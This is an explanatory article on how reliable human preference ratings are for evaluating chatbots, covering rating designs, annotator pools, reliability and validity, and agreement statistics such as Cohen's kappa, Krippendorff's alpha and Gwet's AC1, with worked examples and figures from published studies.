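# How reliable human preference ratings are for evaluating chatbots

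## How people are asked to rate chatbots

Human preference ratings are people's judgements of chatbot output, such as which of two replies is better or how good a whole conversation was. Developers and researchers collect them, sometimes by the hundred thousand, to compare and train chatbots. The people who give the ratings, usually called annotators, often disagree with one another about the same reply and sometimes contradict their own answers from a few days earlier. How reliable a rating is therefore depends on how it was collected, starting with what the annotator saw and what the question was.

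Developers ask people to rate chatbots because much of what a chatbot writes has no single correct answer. A program can check whether a booking system reserved the right flight, but open conversation has no equivalent test. *Open-Domain Conversational Agents* (Roller, Boureau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the question "What are you doing tonight?", which has many good answers that share almost no words. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU count the overlap between a reply and a reference answer, so a good reply in different words scores badly. Perplexity, another standard measure, reflects how much probability a model assigns to a reference text. Changing how the model picks its words can greatly change human ratings while perplexity stays almost the same.

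The ratings are used most visibly in public rankings. Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena, then LMArena) is a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, and it turns their votes into a leaderboard. The gaps between chatbots can be very small. Two points separated seventh place from tenth in the ranking for 16 to 22 November 2026, according to 凤凰网's Chinese-language report *AI大模型周榜* (2026).

Developers also use preference judgements to train reward models, which are programs that score replies and so steer a chatbot's training. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember facts about their users, sets out the standard form. If R(q, a) is the score of reply a to query q, the probability that an annotator prefers a to b is

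P(a preferred to b) = σ(R(q, a) − R(q, b)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. Training adjusts R until these probabilities fit the choices that annotators made, careless choices included.

Finally, human ratings are used to check model judges, the language models that now do much of this rating in place of people. Researchers have mostly defended model judges by showing that their scores correlate with human scores. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues object in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) that this correlation proves little if the human scores are doubtful.

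### The question

In a pairwise comparison, the annotator sees two replies or two conversations and picks one. *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) asked workers "Which next response from your partner would you prefer in a long conversation?" and did not allow ties. Other designs do. Arena gives voters four options: A is better, B is better, tie, and both are bad. Voters who choose "both are bad" are judging the replies against their own standard instead of against each other.

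How often people choose a tie depends on the question. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) had 23,404 paid participants chat with two models and then pick a winner or declare a tie on each of five criteria. Ties made up 10% of answers about the overall winner but 65% of those about trust, ethics and safety, probably because an ordinary chat gives people little to judge safety by. Without a tie option, many of those tied answers would have been close to random.

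A second type of question measures how strongly a rater prefers one response. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose among "A much better", "A slightly better", "about the same" and the two matching options for B. This scale lets researchers separate strong preferences from slight ones, which a plain pairwise vote does not. The study trained and tested its reward model only on the "much better" judgements, because participants who saw a pair again were less likely to repeat a "slightly better" judgement.

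A Likert rating scores one item by itself, commonly from 1 to 5. A 3 means "middling", not "no difference" as it does on the five-point preference scale. Likert ratings don't require a second chatbot, and they can show that every chatbot tested is poor. However, people are worse at placing a thing on an absolute scale than at comparing two things. Roller and colleagues add that the first chatbot an annotator scores can influence the scores that follow, and that the pool of annotators shifts over time, so a new chatbot's scores are hard to compare with last year's. Smith and colleagues ran into the second problem when their scores varied so much with the day of collection that they had to rate all four of their chatbots at the same time. Pairwise comparison has its own drawback, since ten chatbots make 45 possible pairs.

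### From one reply to a whole conversation

Suppose Dana asks a chatbot for a vegetarian dinner for six, and it suggests a mushroom lasagne. She says one guest cannot eat dairy, and it switches to a lentil pie. She asks for a shopping list, and the list includes butter.

For a single-turn rating, an annotator would see only Dana's first request and the chatbot's lasagne suggestion, perhaps next to another chatbot's chickpea curry. The task is quick, but the annotator couldn't catch the butter because it comes up later in the conversation.

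A researcher could instead show the annotator the first two exchanges as a fixed history and ask for a judgement of the shopping list. Every chatbot under test continues from the same text, which makes the comparison tidy. *HEART* (2026), a benchmark for emotional support, works this way: models and human writers each continued 300 dialogue histories, and 15 annotators judged each pair of continuations. The butter now shows. A chatbot's trouble with its own earlier replies still does not, because someone else may have written the history. Roller and colleagues note that a chatbot which repeats itself over several turns passes this test undetected. (They call the procedure "single-turn" too, as many papers do, although the annotator reads a history first.)

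In per-turn rating, workers judge each reply during a live conversation. In one version that Smith and colleagues tried, the worker chose between replies from two chatbots after every message, and the conversation continued from the chosen reply. By the third turn, each chatbot might be responding to a conversation partly written by the other. In another version, the worker talked to one chatbot and marked each reply as engaging, human-like or interesting, or as none of these.

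A whole-conversation rating combines everything the chatbot said into one judgment. Smith and colleagues collected it as a 1-to-5 score at the end of a chat, and also by showing workers two finished conversations and asking "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Petrova and colleagues had each participant talk to two chatbots at once for at least three turns, with every message going to both. Both chatbots therefore received the same messages, but a follow-up prompted by one chatbot's reply may fit the other's badly. In Dana's case, the annotator must weigh two sensible suggestions against one pat of butter, and we can't tell from the rating alone how they did so.

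Visitors to public arenas decide when to vote, and most vote early. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) studied 137,293 votes from Compar:IA, a French government site similar to Arena. Only about 11% of them came after more than one user message.

### Taking part or reading along

An outside reader has only the text and doesn't know how long a list Dana wanted or how much the guest matters to her. Svikhnushina and Pu (2024), in *Online vs Offline*, measured how much this changes ratings, using 1,920 conversations in which people had role-played emotional situations with four chatbots and then rated them. Outside readers, three per rating task, scored the same conversations. Their scores correlated with the participants' at only 0.32, where 1 would be a perfect match. Average scores for whole systems correlated far better, at 0.97, but the readers' ratings clearly distinguished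 only one of the four chatbots from the others. Some of the mismatch probably comes from the readers' own inconsistency, since their agreement with one another was barely above chance (at best 0.11 on alpha, a statistic that corrects for chance agreement).

Some of the disagreement also seems to come from real differences in experience. *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (2022) examined 33 dialogues that the user and an outside annotator had rated at least two points apart. The main reason was that they differed in their patience with long or short replies. Outside annotators also overlooked things that had annoyed the user, such as out-of-date answers.

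Many people can read and rate a conversation that only one person had. This is a large advantage because researchers need several judgements of the same item to measure disagreement directly. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) wanted to compare groups of annotators but could not use PRISM, a well-known collection of preference data, because each of its conversations had a single participant.

### Who the annotators are

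Most published studies of this kind rely on crowdworkers, whom researchers hire by the task through platforms such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Petrova and colleagues paid £9 an hour, and workers in the memory study earned $14. Researchers can easily recruit crowdworkers in large numbers and can ask for particular ages or countries. Some crowdworkers rush, so researchers filter the results, some much more strictly than others. Petrova and colleagues removed fewer than 1.6% of participants, while Svikhnushina and Pu rejected a quarter of all completed assignments.

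Experts cost more than crowdworkers and are harder to recruit. Smith and colleagues, drawing on earlier work, say that experts agree with one another more than crowdworkers do, so fewer ratings are needed to detect a real difference between chatbots. However, in MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 comparisons, Jha found that the two experts gave different answers about half the time. On the 2,885 comparisons where the crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the experts, the two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of cases. All three model judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowdworkers more than with the experts, by roughly four to seven percentage points, so a model judge's measured agreement with humans depends partly on which humans the researchers hired.

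The third source of ratings is volunteers, whom LMArena's *FAQ* describes as a mix of enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users. They ask their own questions and, being unpaid, have no financial reason to hurry. The site reveals the chatbots' names only after the vote and counts only these blind votes towards its ranking. But the voters weren't selected to be representative, and Petrova and colleagues criticise such rankings for this and for relying on brief interactions.

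### Reliability and validity

A rating procedure is reliable if repeating it would give the same answer, and valid if it measures what the researcher meant to measure. Chehbouni and colleagues take this distinction from measurement theory in the social sciences. They link low reliability to random errors, which scatter repeated measurements, and low validity to systematic errors, which push measurements in one direction.

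The same people can be reliable on one question and unreliable on another. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, analysed 1.26 million blind Arena votes on chatbots whose versions never changed. For fourteen pairs of chatbots that voters often compared in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The stronger chatbot's share of decisive votes showed no trend across the 2024 data. Voters seem to have become harder to please without changing their minds about which chatbot was better. A developer who tracked only the "both are bad" votes would have concluded that the chatbots were getting worse.

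High reliability does not make a rating valid. Suppose a developer wants to know which of two chatbots is more accurate about history. One gives a wrong date in a confident, well laid-out paragraph, and the other gives the right date in a flat sentence. If a hundred annotators who do not know the date prefer the paragraph, and prefer it again next month, their ratings are perfectly reliable but wrong as a measure of accuracy. Hosking and colleagues (2024) found that people do give too little weight to factual errors in their feedback, and that an assertive tone biases their judgments.

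Formatting is a less clear case. On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found that a reply with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival had 11% higher odds of winning, after allowing for length, wording, other formatting and which chatbot wrote it. That would raise an even chance of winning to about 53%. The bold text itself may have swayed voters, or better-organised answers may tend to contain more of it, and the data cannot show which. When the researchers compared the rankings with outside benchmarks, adjusting for style did not make them better measures of capability. Whether the effect of bold text is a problem depends largely on what the ranking is for. Compar:IA presents its ranking as a measure of what people prefer, and that includes a liking for bold text.

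### Noise and taste

Two annotators may disagree because one of them misread the reply, clicked the wrong button or picked at random between two replies that seemed equal. This variation is called noise because it reflects no stable difference in quality or taste. Annotators may also disagree because they want different things. For example, one may like a bare shopping list while the other wants quantities, and both would answer the same way tomorrow. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) also points out that annotators with identical instructions can balance values differently, for example by giving more or less weight to safety.

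A simple count of votes doesn't show whether people disagree because their tastes differ or because their answers are noisy. Suppose 100 people compare two replies and 60 choose A. Those 60 might firmly prefer A while the other 40 firmly prefer B, or all 100 might lean slightly towards A and each pick it with a probability of 0.6 on any given day. If the researcher asks everyone again, all 100 will repeat their answer in the first case, but only about 52 will in the second (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52). Adding annotators helps in the second case, because it averages out the noise and makes the shared leaning towards A clearer. In the first case, it only measures the 60–40 split more exactly, and 40% of people would still be better off with B.

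Consistent differences between groups also suggest that ratings reflect taste. Petrova and colleagues found that one Mistral model ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 but fifth among those over 55. In Britain, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. Careless rating is unlikely to produce a similar drop in both countries, although ranks exaggerate the difference when models have close scores.

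The cause of any single disagreement usually stays unknown. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues for preserving real differences of opinion in preference data, but acknowledges that separating them from mistakes remains a practical challenge. Results from asking people the same question twice suggest that both contribute. When ten participants in the memory study judged 75 of their own comparisons again after three days, they chose the same reply in 51 (68%).

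## Measuring agreement between annotators

Two people who flipped coins to choose between reply A and reply B would match half the time, so a match rate of 68% is only 18 points above chance. Researchers therefore usually report a chance-corrected statistic alongside the raw percentage. Several such statistics exist, and on the same ratings one can be near zero while another is near 0.8.

### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

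Percent agreement is the number of items on which two annotators gave the same label, divided by the number of items they both labelled. Suppose two annotators compare the same 100 pairs of replies, with no tie option:

| | Second annotator chose A | Second annotator chose B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator chose A | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| First annotator chose B | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

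They match on 45 + 20 = 65 pairs, so percent agreement is 65%.

Some of those matches would have happened even if neither annotator had read the replies. The first chose A 60% of the time and the second 65%. If their choices were unrelated, both would choose A in 0.60 × 0.65 = 39% of pairs and both would choose B in 0.40 × 0.35 = 14%. Chance agreement is therefore 53%. Cohen's kappa measures how far the annotators got beyond it:

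κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the chance agreement. Here κ = (0.65 − 0.53) / (1 − 0.53) ≈ 0.26, so the annotators covered about a quarter of the distance between chance and perfect agreement. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means fewer matches than chance would produce.

Cohen's kappa is meant for two annotators who sort the same items into categories with no natural order. Fleiss' kappa, a related statistic, works for larger groups as long as every item has the same number of ratings.

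### Ordered scales, larger groups and missing ratings

On a 1-to-5 scale, ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as just as bad as a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

κ_w = 1 − (Σ w_ij o_ij) / (Σ w_ij e_ij).

Here o_ij is the share of items that the first annotator scored i and the second scored j, e_ij is the share expected by chance, and w_ij is the penalty for that combination. With linear weights, the penalty is the distance between the scores, so the penalty for scores of 1 and 5 is four times the penalty for scores of 4 and 5. With quadratic weights, it is sixteen times as large. Weighted kappa suits two annotators who use an ordered scale, such as a Likert scale.

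Crowdsourced ratings rarely look like that. Dozens of people each rate a small share of the items, and no two of them rate quite the same set. Krippendorff's alpha copes with any number of annotators and with missing ratings:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e.

D_o is the average difference between two ratings of the same item, and D_e is the average difference between two ratings taken at random from the whole pool. The researcher chooses how to measure a difference. For categories it is usually 0 for a match and 1 for a mismatch, and for numerical scores it is often the squared gap.

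In the example of 100 pairs, alpha is 0.257 and Cohen's kappa is 0.255. Alpha pools everyone's labels before calculating chance agreement, whereas kappa uses each annotator's own label frequencies, so the two differ more when one annotator chooses A much more often than the other. *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a guide to agreement statistics for language research, calls them mathematically equivalent in this simple case, which is only approximately true.

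Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different chance term. With K labels, of which label k makes up an average share π_k of the annotators' answers, the formulas are

AC1 = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e), with P_e = (1 / (K − 1)) × Σ π_k (1 − π_k).

With two labels, P_e simplifies to 2π(1 − π). The annotators in the example chose A 62.5% of the time on average, so P_e is about 0.47 and AC1 is about 0.34. AC1 works for two or more annotators and unordered categories, and a weighted version, AC2, covers ordered scales. Researchers mostly use AC1 when one label is much more common than the others.

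### When one label dominates

Suppose two annotators judge whether each of 100 messages sounds natural. They both call 80 of the messages natural and disagree on the other 20, with each annotator calling a different ten natural. Their 80% agreement looks better than the 65% above.

The annotators agreed on 80% of items, but each used "natural" 90 times out of 100, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ −0.11, slightly worse than chance. For AC1, the chance term is 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%, which gives (0.80 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) ≈ 0.76. As one label's share approaches 100%, the chance term approaches 1 in kappa and 0 in AC1.

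Statisticians call a low kappa despite high agreement the "kappa paradox". Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) report an example in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, where three evaluators classified 57 medical trials. All three agreed on whether a trial had randomised individuals or whole communities in 84.2% of cases. Nearly all the answers were "individuals", so kappa was only 0.042, while AC1 was 0.881. They calculate that the problem becomes noticeable once one label covers more than about 60% of items, and suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate.

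That advice goes too far. Two annotators who read nothing and pressed "natural" at random nine times out of ten would match on about 82% of messages. Their kappa would be about 0, as it should be, but their AC1 would be about 0.78, higher than that of the two annotators who did read the messages.

Which coefficient is more useful depends on what the researcher wants from the labels. In the example, the annotators never agreed that a message was unnatural, so their labels could not give a developer a reliable list of unnatural messages to fix, and the negative kappa correctly reflects this. If the developer only wanted to know whether most messages sound natural, it would matter more that both annotators rated 90% of the messages natural, which neither coefficient measures.

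In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026) checked whether the simulated user's messages sounded natural in conversations they had built to test chatbots. Thirty-eight crowdworkers rated 421 of the messages on a four-point scale, with three people rating each message, and the researchers then reduced the scale to natural or unnatural. The majority called 82.1% of the messages natural, and all three raters called only 2.6% unnatural. Yet Cohen's kappa was 0.057 and alpha was 0.069.

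Lopsided labels probably account for part of that. Zheng and colleagues add that most disagreements were a matter of degree, since only 14.2% involved the two extreme labels. But individual crowdworkers called anywhere from 11.9% to 100% of their messages natural. Each of them had a mix of short and long conversations, so some probably didn't get much worse messages than others. They seem to have applied very different standards, and switching to AC1 would only hide that disagreement.

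The same ratings can show "weak" or "strong" agreement depending on the coefficient used. In *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, three annotators labelled 125 replies as biased or unbiased, and one label was much more common than the other. Raw agreement was 0.74, but Fleiss' kappa was only 0.35. Randolph's kappa, which assumes that all labels are equally likely by chance, was 0.65, and AC1 was 0.76.

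With three annotators, "percent agreement" can mean either the share of replies on which all three agreed or the average agreement between pairs. The coefficients use pairwise agreement, and because AC1 subtracts chance agreement, it can't be higher than the pairwise figure. The AC1 here is higher than the raw agreement of 0.74, but the figures are consistent if 0.74 is the share of replies on which all three agreed. Pairwise agreement would then be about 0.83.

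Numerical scores have the same problem when all the items are about equally good. In *Multilingual, Multimodal Pipeline for Creating Authentic and Structured Fact-Checked Claim Dataset* (2026), annotators scored model-written output from 0 to 10. 73% of the paired scores were within one point of each other and AC2 averaged 0.764, but alpha averaged only 0.157. For the coherence of the written justifications, alpha was −0.043 even though the average gap between scores was less than half a point. The annotators broadly agreed on how good the justifications were, but the scores couldn't show which ones were better, which usually matters more when comparing chatbots.

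### Ties

People differ a lot in how readily they declare a tie. Two annotators can see the same slight advantage for response A and still give different labels, because one chooses A and the other calls it a tie.

In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026), two language-technology researchers independently ranked four machine-written research proposals on each of ten topics, using five criteria and with ties allowed. Ma and colleagues converted the rankings into 150 pairwise comparisons between their own system's proposals and the others. The two researchers gave the same answer in 44.0% of the comparisons and picked opposite winners in 10.0%. In the remaining 46.0%, one declared a tie and the other picked a winner.

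One of the two annotators declared a tie in 30% to 83% of comparisons, depending on the criterion, while the other never did so in more than 17%. On clarity, they gave the same answer only 20% of the time, but every disagreement was between a tie and a preference, never between opposite preferences. On feasibility, they preferred opposite proposals in about one comparison in six.

Both headline figures are poor summaries of agreement. The 44.0% figure counts it as a full disagreement when one annotator answers "tie" and the other has a slight preference. The 90.0% figure counts only opposite choices as disagreement, so an annotator who always answered "tie" would never disagree with anyone. If one annotator tied half the time, the other tied a tenth of the time, and both otherwise picked winners at random, they would still avoid contradiction in 77.5% of comparisons. It is more informative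 to measure agreement only where both people picked a winner. The published numbers imply that the two researchers picked the same winner in between 73% and 81% of those comparisons.

Ties can also distort comparisons between people and model judges. In the same study, people agreed exactly with the two model judges 63.7% and 65.0% of the time, but with each other only 44.0% of the time. Opposite preferences were similarly rare in all of these pairings, at 7.3% to 10.0%. Most of the difference came from how often each judge declared a tie, so the higher agreement doesn't show that the models understood human preferences better than another human did.

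A researcher who wants a chance-corrected figure has to decide what a tie is. Suppose two annotators make 100 comparisons. The first chooses A 50 times, a tie 25 times and B 25 times, and the second chooses A 45 times, a tie 30 times and B 25 times. They give the same answer 55 times (30 for A, 10 ties and 15 for B). In 35 comparisons one declares a tie and the other doesn't, and in the remaining 10 they pick opposite winners, five each way. The same answers then give four different kappas:

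| Treatment of ties | Comparisons used | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A tie is a third label, unrelated to A and B | 100 | 0.29 |
| A tie lies halfway between A and B, linear weights | 100 | 0.37 |
| A tie lies halfway between A and B, quadratic weights | 100 | 0.44 |
| Leave out every comparison in which either annotator declared a tie | 55 | 0.61 |

The middle two rows seem the most sensible for preference data, because a tie disagrees less with "A is better" than "B is better" does. Leaving ties out shows only whether annotators agree when both have a clear enough view to choose. It also discards 45% of the data here, probably the hardest comparisons.

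Researchers often treat ties as a third label. Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) did so in *LLMAdBench* when they measured agreement among eight model judges, and they warn that different tie rates change both raw and chance-corrected agreement. On one question, GPT-5.4 declared a tie in 0.8% of comparisons and Llama 4 Maverick in 72.3%. Those two judges could have agreed on at most about 29% of comparisons, even if they had never preferred opposite replies.

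### Why averages can be reliable when single ratings are not

The statistics so far describe how well one annotator's rating matches another's. But an evaluation usually averages several ratings of each item, or takes a majority vote, and then combines the results for many items into a score for each chatbot.

For numerical ratings, researchers often measure reliability as the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items. The usual statistic is the intraclass correlation coefficient, or ICC. Suppose that share is 0.3 for a single rating, with the other 0.7 coming from annotators' individual errors and quirks. If those errors are independent, some will be too high and others too low, and averaging k ratings divides their variance by k. With five annotators the 0.7 shrinks to 0.14, and reliability rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.14) ≈ 0.68. The general rule is the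 Spearman–Brown formula:

r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r),

where r is the reliability of one rating and r_k is the reliability of the average of k ratings. Starting from r = 0.3, the formula gives 0.56 for three annotators, 0.68 for five and 0.90 for twenty.

The formula applies to reliabilities of this kind, not to percent agreement. It also assumes that annotators make independent errors. If an assertive tone sways all of them in the same way, averaging their ratings doesn't remove the error. The shared error also raises the measured reliability, because it counts as a real difference between items.

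Averaging over many items also makes ratings more reliable. In Svikhnushina and Pu's study, outside readers disagreed about single conversations, but their average rating for each chatbot, taken over hundreds of conversations, closely tracked the participants' average. Low agreement on single items therefore doesn't by itself show that a comparison between chatbots is unreliable.

One way to test the combined result directly is to calculate it separately for each half of the data and see whether the two match. *LLMAdBench* illustrates what this can and cannot establish. Ai and colleagues wanted to know where in a chatbot's reply people would least mind an advertisement. They took 258 conversations and placed the same advertisement at the front, early, late or at the end of the reply, with or without a "Sponsored" label. Annotators compared the versions two at a time on six questions.

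To check reliability, the researchers randomly divided the conversations into two halves. In each half they estimated how strongly people preferred each of the four positions, then calculated the correlation between the two sets of scores. Because each set used only half the data, they applied the Spearman–Brown formula with k = 2 to estimate the reliability of the full set. They repeated this for 100 random splits. For overall preference, split-half reliability was 0.975 with the label and 0.966 without it.

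These figures are strong evidence that a different sample of similar conversations would produce much the same scores for the four positions, but they don't show that two people would agree about a particular reply. The dataset contains 18,576 human judgements, which is the product of 258 conversations, six pairs of positions, two labelling conditions and six questions. Each comparison therefore has only one answer per question, so nobody can calculate human inter-annotator agreement from the dataset. The researchers also didn't split the annotators into separate groups, so the test can't show whether a new group would have the same tastes.

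The best of the eight model judges matched the human answers only 48.1% of the time with the label and 50.3% without it. Ai and colleagues conclude that model judges are unreliable substitutes for people. But without knowing how often a second person would have given the same answer as the first, we can't tell whether an accuracy of about 50% is poor or close to the best possible. The paper does have separate evidence for its conclusion, since on average the judges gave inconsistent verdicts in 31% of comparisons when the two versions swapped places.

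### What an evaluation needs to report

A table of counts like the one at the start of this section is the most useful thing to publish, because a reader can use it to calculate whichever coefficient suits the question. Without the table, a reader needs the percent agreement, the frequency of each label and the exact name of the coefficient, including any weights and the treatment of ties. With three or more annotators, the report should also specify whether "agreement" refers to pairs of annotators or to the whole group. Such details are often missing. James cites Klie and colleagues (2024), who reviewed 591 language datasets and found that many dataset papers report kappa-type figures without accounting for lopsided labels, sample size or the annotators' expertise.

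Readers also need to know how many people rated each item, whether the same people rated all of them, and whether they worked independently. After the first round of labelling in *DyMT-ESB*, the annotators reviewed the replies on which they had differed from a model judge. They were shown the model's label and reasoning, and recorded whether they found the label acceptable. Fleiss' kappa among the annotators rose from 0.35 to 0.68, and Cohen's kappa between their majority view and the model rose from 0.31 to 0.91. Hida and colleagues state that the later figures are not an independent measure of agreement. A paper that reported only those figures would be very misleading.

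If an evaluation uses averaged ratings, it should report the reliability of those averages and the number of ratings in each. The ICC has separate versions for single ratings and for averages, and the two can differ as much as the 0.3 and 0.9 above. An ICC of 0.9 reported without these details could describe twenty fairly erratic annotators or one very consistent one.

Agreement figures should also have a confidence interval that accounts for how the items are related. The 150 comparisons in the research-proposal study came from only ten topics, so Ma and colleagues resampled whole topics to estimate the uncertainty. Their agreement figure of 44.0% had a 95% interval of 30% to 58%. In the medical example, the interval around the kappa of 0.042 ran from −1 to 1, the full range of possible values.

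Verbal grades are a poor replacement for these details. Many papers use a scale from Landis and Koch (1977), on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. The scale was also designed for kappa. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* applies it to both kappa and AC1, and agreement on one set of psychiatric diagnoses is "moderate" with kappa (0.565) but "substantial" with AC1 (0.757). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against using the scale for AC1.

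A few sentences are enough to report the first example in this section adequately. Two annotators independently judged the same 100 pairs of replies, with no tie option. The first chose reply A 60 times and the second 65 times, and they agreed on 65 pairs. Kappa was 0.26, with an approximate 95% interval of 0.06 to 0.45. That interval runs from "slight" to "moderate" on Landis and Koch's scale, so 100 pairs are too few even to determine which label applies.

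## How often annotators agree about single replies

When two people each pick the better of two replies, they typically agree about 60% to 75% of the time. Agreement can exceed 85% when one reply is plainly better or the question is narrow, and can fall close to chance on questions such as which argument is more persuasive.

### Figures from early preference training

The early papers on training language models with human feedback give a first set of agreement figures. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon and colleagues, 2020) asked annotators to choose between two summaries of a Reddit post. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022, known as the InstructGPT paper) had contractors rank four to nine replies to each prompt. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai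 and colleagues, 2022) had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two replies at every turn. In *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois and colleagues, 2023), crowdworkers chose between two replies to a single instruction. For *Llama 2* (2023), three annotators compared replies to each of about 4,000 prompts on a seven-point scale.

| Study | Whose answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with each other | 72% |
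| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with researchers | 77% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other | 73% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened annotators with each other | 72.6% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened annotators with each other | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |
| Dubois and colleagues | One crowdworker with the majority of three others | 66% |
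| *Llama 2* | Three annotators | AC2 of 0.37 to 0.55 |

The studies counted agreement in different ways and gave people choices of different difficulty, so ranking the annotators by these numbers would be a mistake.

### Why the percentages are not comparable

Agreement rates depend heavily on how many options annotators choose from. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes an earlier project by Ziegler and colleagues in which researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time, compared with 73% among Stiennon's researchers. Ziegler's team chose among four texts, so random choice would have given 25% agreement, compared with 50% for Stiennon's team, who chose between two. If we treat all options as equally likely by chance, Ziegler's researchers covered (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 47% of the distance between chance and perfect agreement, and Stiennon's covered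 (0.73 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 46%.

The way a study handles ties also affects its agreement rate. When Stiennon and colleagues compared annotators with researchers, they left out every comparison in which either person was indifferent. Bai and colleagues left out comparisons in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference. AlpacaFarm's crowdworkers had no tie option, so they had to guess when two replies seemed equal, and those guesses lower their measured agreement.

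Some researchers count half an agreement when one annotator declares a tie and the other picks a winner. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reports 72% agreement under this rule. The two language-technology researchers in the research-proposal study gave exactly the same answer in 44% of comparisons, and their agreement would be 67% under this rule.

Agreement rates also depend on whom each annotator is compared with. If 70% of people prefer reply A in every pair, two annotators will match 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²). One annotator will match the majority of three others 61% of the time, and the majority of a group of three that includes their own vote 79% of the time. AlpacaFarm's 66% is agreement with a majority of three others, so it corresponds to between 62% and 66% agreement between two individuals, depending on how evenly the disagreement was spread across pairs.

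Other factors also complicate Bai and colleagues' 63% agreement figure. The crowdworkers had written the conversations, while the researchers only read them. The crowdworkers also used their own idea of "helpful" and weren't trained to match the researchers. And the roughly 320 examples may have been unusually hard, since the reward model was several points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

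### How different the replies are

Even within one study, agreement varies with which replies are compared. Stiennon and colleagues agreed with each other on about 65% of their hardest comparisons, between two summaries by the same model, and about 80% of their easiest, between a model's summary and a human-written one. After they discussed the comparisons, agreement rose to about 95%. Some of the original disagreement must therefore have come from details that one person had missed or criteria they had read differently, though people also tend to give way to one another in discussion.

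Even a small difference between two texts can be obvious. The same team asked annotators to improve summaries with very small edits, then showed both versions to other people, who preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. They preferred it only 76.4% of the time when the edit had made the summary shorter.

*Llama 2* shows a similar pattern for chatbots. Agreement was at the low end of the 0.37 to 0.55 range when two models had similar win rates, as the largest Llama 2 model and ChatGPT did, and at the high end when one model was clearly stronger. Meta's helpfulness reward model matched the annotator's choice in 80.7% of the helpfulness comparisons marked "significantly better", but in only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure", where choices are nearly random and so can't be predicted reliably.

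Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, built this contrast into SAGE, a test for model judges. Each question comes with six answers. In the easy set, six models of very different strength, from Gemini 2.5 Pro down to Llama 3.2 1B, wrote one answer each. In the hard set, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. For a human baseline, 20 graduate students judged pairs of answers from a sample of 50 questions. In a timing test, annotators took an average of 7.3 minutes per easy pair and 10.4 minutes per hard pair.

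For every pair, one student saw answer A first and another saw answer B first. The inconsistency score is the share of pairs on which their verdicts conflicted, including those where one student chose a tie and the other had a preference. The score was 0.145 on the easy set and 0.332 on the hard set, so the two students agreed on about 86% and 67% of pairs, respectively.

No student in Feng and colleagues' study judged the same pair twice, so it can't establish their conclusion that even qualified people struggle to maintain consistent preferences. It measures disagreement between people, along with any effect of the order in which the answers appeared. As a judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro had lower inconsistency than the students, at 0.072 and 0.250, but it gave both verdicts itself, while the students' two verdicts came from different people. Using two different models would have made the comparison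 closer.

### SAGE's transitivity score

SAGE also measures whether a set of verdicts fits a single ranking. If A beats B and B beats C, then A should beat C. For a question Q, the score is

TOV(Q) = min over rankings O of Σ 1[y_ij ≠ p_ij],

where y_ij is the verdict on answers i and j when i comes first, p_ij is the verdict that ranking O implies, and the sum counts mismatches. Rankings may contain ties. Six answers make 15 pairs, and two orders make 30 verdicts, so the score is the smallest number of those 30 verdicts that would have to change before they all fitted one ranking. The students averaged 2.239 on the easy set and 6.523 on the hard set.

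Most of each score counts the same disagreements again, so these numbers are weaker evidence of muddled reasoning than they seem. If two students give conflicting verdicts on a pair, no ranking can fit both, so at least one verdict has to change. On the easy set, this alone accounts for 0.145 × 15 ≈ 2.2 changes, nearly the whole score. On the hard set, it accounts for about 5.0 of the 6.5.

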